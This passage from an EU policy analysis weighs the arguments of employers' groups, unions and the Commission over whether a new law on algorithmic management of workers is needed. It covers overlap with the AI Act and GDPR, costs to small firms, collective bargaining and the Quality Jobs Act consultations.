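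If the same exposure to algorithmic management calls for the same protection, freelancers should have it too. The legal reason for treating them differently is that the EU's power to set minimum working conditions under Article 153 TFEU concerns workers. But in the Platform Work Directive, EU lawmakers used the treaty article on data protection as an additional basis for the rules that cover self-employed couriers, and they could do the same in a new law.

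### CEC European Managers

CEC European Managers shares some of Eurocadres' concerns. In *EU Managers put leadership on the Artificial Intelligence agenda*, it criticised AI tools that flag signs of depression, burnout or an intention to leave, saying they were "pushing the limits" of privacy. Parliament's proposed ban on processing data about emotional and psychological states would cover many such tools.

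CEC has a different emphasis. It regards a lack of leadership and management skills as an obstacle to using AI well, and it wants legislation to stay as close as possible to the reality of managers' work. It is also taking part in a project co-funded by the EU to equip managers for AI, according to *« AI Manage », un projet européen pour outiller les manageurs*, a page by CFE-CGC, a French union for managerial staff that is also a partner in the project. Training would help the sales manager notice that the program had miscounted the cancellations, but it would not protect her from her director.

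On 4 December 2025, less than two weeks before the plenary vote, CEC European Managers' *Why the latest EU Commission’s Roadmap Matters for Managers* (2025) called for a balanced approach that draws on managers' expertise and warned against uniform solutions. CEC was responding to the Commission's general plans for job quality, not to Parliament's report. CEC does not seem opposed to EU action as such. Its *Reply to the First-Phase Consultation under Article 154 TFEU* (2026) welcomed the consultation on a possible Quality Jobs Act, and CEC's president, Maxime Legrand, spoke alongside Andrzej Buła at an event on algorithmic management held by CESI, another European trade union confederation.

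CEC's interest in skills fits the law Eurocadres wants, since Parliament already asks for trained overseers. CEC's warning about uniform solutions is harder to reconcile with equal rights for all employees, unless CEC only means that companies should be free to choose how they comply.

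## Whether a new law is needed: employers, unions and the Commission

CEC warned against uniform solutions, but the large employers' organisations oppose any new law. On 11 December 2025, six days before the plenary vote, employers and business representatives used DIGITALEUROPE's *Joint statement on the European Parliament's INL on AI at work* (2025) to ask Members of the European Parliament (MEPs) to delete the word "legislative" from the report and reject the annex, which contains the recommendations. ("INL" is Parliament's code for a legislative-initiative report.) Parliament deleted the word through the EPP's split vote but kept the annex. The timing does not prove that the employers' statement influenced the split vote.

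BusinessEurope (2026), the main employers' confederation at EU level, set out the fuller case in January, arguing that good jobs come from competitive companies and that more rules would slow the spread of AI and hold back productivity. It cites a survey in which 62% of Europeans viewed robots and AI at work positively and 70% thought they improved productivity. Those answers concern AI in general, and an engineer who welcomes a program that checks her calculations can still object to one that scores her e-mails.

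Unions want binding rules, and ETUC (2026) asked for them in its reply to the Commission. *Towards a quality jobs act* (Pape, 2026), a briefing for MEPs, summarises the ETUC's demand as regulation based on the "human in control principle". Read strictly, that principle goes further than Parliament's proposal, which would let software change an employee's shifts without anyone's approval.

### Whether existing law is enough

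Employers say that the AI Act, the GDPR and existing labour law already form a comprehensive framework. Bitkom named the articles it had in mind before the plenary vote. The list in Bitkom's *Quality Jobs Act* (2026), a position paper from January, also includes Article 86 of the AI Act, on the right to an explanation. Both lists include Articles 7 to 10 of the Platform Work Directive, which protect only people who work through platforms. The other articles give an ordinary employee much less than Parliament wants:

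| What Parliament wants | What Bitkom cites | What an employee outside platform work has |
|---|---|---|
| Written notice of the systems in use | AI Act, Articles 13, 26 and 50; GDPR, Articles 12 to 15 | Notice of high-risk AI, and information about her personal data |
| Explanation of a decision | AI Act, Article 86 | An explanation if the decision rests on high-risk AI and significantly harms her |
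| Human oversight | AI Act, Articles 14 and 26; GDPR, Article 22 | Trained overseers for high-risk AI, and safeguards against decisions that software takes alone |
| Bans on processing certain data | GDPR, Article 88 | The GDPR's general rules, plus any workplace rules her country has added |

Employers are right that the rules would overlap for high-risk AI. A company that ranks applicants with a trained model would have to tell them about it under the AI Act and again under a new law. *AI at work* (2026), a paper by the German employers' confederation BDA, proposes cross-references between the existing laws, based on a "once-only principle". BDA wants these instead of a new law, but a new law could include them too, so that one notice would satisfy both it and the AI Act. Parliament has already asked the Commission to avoid duplication.

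A new law would duplicate little for other software, such as the spreadsheet that plans the shop assistant's shifts. According to Inside Privacy's *Algorithmic Management*, a Commission study of March 2025 found that laws such as the GDPR address some of the risks to workers but not others. *Regulating AI at Work* (2026), a University of Oxford policy brief by a team led by the law professor Jeremias Adams-Prassl, describes the harms as "largely unaddressed" by existing frameworks and sets out eight options for regulation.

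BusinessEurope also treats the Platform Work Directive inconsistently. It lists the directive among the laws that already govern AI at work, but rejects it as a benchmark for new rules because EU lawmakers designed it for "a very specific type of companies". If the directive suits only platforms, it can't count as existing protection for workers at other companies.

Employers have a good case for clearer rules. As Pape notes, the GDPR is open to interpretation on whether and when employers may use certain forms of monitoring. BusinessEurope wants a tool that brings all the existing requirements together. That would help a company that wants to comply, but guidance cannot give the shop assistant a right to a review if no law provides one.

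### Whether it is too early

Bitkom called a new law premature because neither the AI Act's high-risk duties nor the national laws implementing the Platform Work Directive were in place. It wants the EU to implement and evaluate both before adding more rules. A year later there is still almost nothing to evaluate, because the AI Act's duties for employment systems now start in December 2027 and the deadline for Member States to implement the directive fell only on 2 December 2026. On that day the Commission urged them to write it into national law "swiftly, fully and effectively", according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026).

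Some gaps in the AI Act are clear without any evaluation, such as its failure to cover software that falls outside its definition of AI. Other questions cannot yet be answered without evidence, such as whether the overseers whom employers appoint under the Act will have the time and confidence to overrule the software. If they do, a second set of oversight rules for the same systems would add little.

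The length of the EU's legislative process also weakens the case for waiting. The Commission proposed the Platform Work Directive in December 2021, the EU adopted it in October 2024, and member states had until December 2026 to implement it, five years after the proposal. On the same timetable, a law proposed in December 2026 would be adopted in October 2029. The AI Act's employment duties would have applied for almost two years by then, and lawmakers could use that experience before settling the final text. If the Commission instead waited for two years of experience before proposing a law, employees would have to wait until about the end of 2034 for it to take effect.

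A drawback of starting work on a new law early is that companies would be preparing for the AI Act while a second law was still changing. But employers also supported the Digital Omnibus, which included the delay to the AI Act's duties, and each postponement makes any further law look premature for longer.

### Software that companies have used for decades

Large industrial companies have long used computer programs to plan shifts. Bitkom objects that Parliament's request would cover these programs, which it says have never put workers' rights or safety at risk. BDA gives task allocation and quality control as further examples of work that software can do without AI. Both are right that Parliament's definition is broad enough to cover such software.

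Whether such software is harmless depends on what it does. One program might rotate four crews through early, late and night shifts in a fixed order. Another, just as old and also without AI, might give the unpopular shifts to whoever had the lowest output last month, which can penalise someone whose output fell because of a broken machine or illness.

Complying would also take less work for the fixed rotation. The employer could describe that system in a paragraph and answer most questions by pointing to the calendar. With the other program, it would have to explain how output affects shifts and deal with complaints about wrong figures. Employers using the simplest software would therefore have the least to do under the same rules, even without an exemption.

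Bitkom would prefer rules that depend on a system's intended use and how severely it could harm health, safety or fundamental rights. This is a reasonable way to decide how strict the duties should be, but it would not clearly exempt Bitkom's own example, since a program that decides who works nights can affect people's health.

BusinessEurope fears that new rules would disrupt established processes. Parliament's text partly avoids this because its consultation rule applies to new systems and updates. A company could keep using its existing shift planner without consulting anyone, though it would still have to notify workers, provide human oversight and give explanations.

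Disruption could be most serious in public services, which SGI Europe's *First phase consultation of social partners under Article 154 TFEU* (2026) concerns. SGI Europe represents employers in fields such as healthcare, energy and transport, which often have to provide a continuous service. For example, if a nurse calls in sick at five in the morning, the hospital's software might assign a colleague to her shift. If a manager had to approve every such change, the ward might be short of staff in the meantime. Parliament would allow the change without a manager's approval, and the colleague could ask for an explanation afterwards.

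### What it would cost small companies

In the DIGITALEUROPE statement, employers say that compliance costs are already "crippling" European innovation in AI, particularly for small and medium-sized companies. Rules on algorithmic management would impose costs, but neither that statement nor BusinessEurope's reply estimates how high they would be. BusinessEurope does give figures for other laws, including an estimate in an annex that recording working hours costs Danish employers around €389 million a year.

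BDA cites a 2023 survey in which 81% of German companies feared additional legal restrictions on AI and 76% felt unsettled by the unclear legal framework. The first figure supports BDA's case against a new law, but the second could support either side, since a clear new rule might reassure companies more than several existing ones whose meaning is disputed.

A small company's main difficulty may be that it did not write the software. For example, the owner of a café with eight employees, who pays a monthly fee for a scheduling app, would have to explain how the app assigns shifts, and she may not know. If 5,000 customers of the app each spent six hours finding out, that would take 30,000 hours in total, while the vendor could write one description for all of them in a few days. A law could therefore save small employers most of this work by making vendors supply the information. Aloisi and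 De Stefano want employers to remain responsible for software they buy, but they also want vendors to be accountable for flawed systems.

Exempting small companies altogether would leave a large gap. The October 2026 Eurobarometer survey of employers that Aloisi and De Stefano cite covered small, medium-sized and "mid-cap" companies (the next size up). In it, 36% named performance monitoring among their current applications.

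Parliament's SME test and its call for proportionate costs answer part of the objection, and the café would be too small for the consultation rule. But its owner would still have to give notice, oversee the app and review decisions on request. Parliament leaves the Commission to decide what is proportionate for her.

### National bargaining systems

BusinessEurope argues that binding rules on social dialogue ignore the autonomy of the social partners and the differences between national systems. BDA wants collective agreements to take precedence over additional EU legislation, because the people who negotiate them know the sector.

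Aloisi and De Stefano also want more bargaining. They argue that workers have no real influence if they hear about a system only shortly before it is installed, so negotiations should cover its introduction and design. They cite an OECD experiment in three German firms, in which consulting workers preserved the productivity gains from new technology and improved job quality. Three firms are weak evidence for the whole EU, and German works councils are unusually strong. Still, the result counts against the idea that involving workers necessarily slows innovation.

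The dispute is about companies that have no agreement. BusinessEurope insists that agreements work only when both parties conclude them freely, which means an employer can decline to negotiate and leave its employees with only the existing law. A legal minimum matters most to these employees, while an employer that already has a good agreement might have to change very little.

BDA's demand for precedence could cover agreements that weaken a law's protections as well as those that strengthen them. Suppose a law gave employees a right to human review within two weeks. One company's agreement might promise an answer within one week from a joint committee of managers and staff. Another's might abolish reviews in return for a pay rise. A directive setting minimum requirements would allow the first agreement but normally not the second.

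The EU treaty already gives national systems considerable protection. Under Article 153 TFEU, Member States can keep stricter rules and can let the social partners implement a directive if both sides ask. BusinessEurope itself supports giving national social partners more scope to do this. In Germany, works councils already have a say in decisions to introduce technology that monitors performance, and a directive of this kind would not take that away.

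Parliament's text is closer to the employers' position here than to that of Aloisi and De Stefano, since it asks for consultation and leaves the final decision to the employer. Buła defended that choice in comments to Poland Insight. He said some on the left thought unions should decide many aspects of company life, but he believed that "the entrepreneur comes first".

### The Commission's reply to Parliament

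In its reply of 10 March 2026, the Commission used arguments from both sides. According to Agence Europe, it said it would consider the need to focus on implementing and enforcing existing protections, clarify those protections and, "where necessary", consider "targeted complementary measures not covered by the current ...". Except for the complementary measures, this is close to what BusinessEurope had asked for in January.

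But the Commission also weakened the employers' main objection. It called the GDPR and the AI Act comprehensive frameworks, yet acknowledged that they only partly cover algorithmic management. It added that neither law prevents the EU from adopting rules more favourable to workers.

"Targeted" measures could be far narrower than the law Parliament asked for. For example, the Commission could extend the right to an explanation to software outside the AI Act but leave out most of the proposed bans on data. It was still checking which of Parliament's demands EU law already met. A parliamentary source told Agence Europe that the Commission's reply was "real doublespeak".

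### The Quality Jobs Act

The Commission's own plans predate Parliament's vote. Its president, Ursula von der Leyen, announced the Quality Jobs Act in her State of the Union speech in September 2025. On 4 December, 13 days before the plenary vote, the Commission began consulting the social partners on whether the EU should act. Agence Europe's *AI at work, health, subcontracting* described the plan as a law or a package of initiatives, not all of them legislative. Parliament's request then gave the Commission a detailed list of measures backed by a large majority.

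Twelve trade union organisations and 22 employer organisations replied to the first consultation, according to the European Commission's *Commission opens second-phase consultation on Quality Jobs Act* (2026). The second ran from 20 July to 28 September 2026. Under Article 154 TFEU, the Commission moves to this stage only if it considers EU action advisable, so by July it had gone further than in its March reply. That did not commit it to legislating in all five areas under consultation: algorithmic management, health and safety, subcontracting, the digital and green transitions, and enforcement.

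On algorithmic management, the European Commission wants to make automated decisions "more transparent and human-centred" and to protect employees from "excessive monitoring". The first aim fits Parliament's demands for notices, explanations and human review, but does not settle which decisions a person must take. The second may be weaker than Parliament's bans. A ban on processing data about emotions applies however little data the employer collects, but under a rule against "excessive" monitoring, an employer could defend occasional mood analysis by arguing that it was proportionate.

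In January BusinessEurope said it was ready to explore talks with the unions on several subjects, including algorithmic management, but the Commission continued to prepare a proposal. On 30 November Aloisi and De Stefano wrote that Commission executive vice-president Roxana Mînzatu hoped the Commission would adopt the act in early December, with a chapter on algorithmic management. They want that chapter to include a duty to suspend harmful systems.

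Susanna Salovaara, who heads the Brussels office of two Finnish trade union confederations, feared that the political climate would weaken the rules, according to Demokraatti's *Pomoni on algoritmi* (2026), a Finnish news report from mid-November.

The act's form could also affect the outcome. *The EU Quality Jobs Act* (Angene, 2026) reports that in August the Commission had not yet confirmed whether it would propose one directive or several. With a single directive, governments that objected to limits on subcontracting could hold up the rules on algorithmic management, or accept them in exchange for concessions elsewhere. Separate directives would avoid that problem, but governments could then reject the one on algorithmic management without losing the rest.

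The Commission had still not published the act on 1 December 2026, when 800 workers rallied outside its headquarters, according to EFBWW, the European construction workers' federation. EFBWW organised the rally with the federations for transport and for food, agriculture and tourism. The three said they would judge the act by whether it contained binding and ambitious measures on subcontracting and labour intermediaries. They did not mention algorithmic management among their demands.
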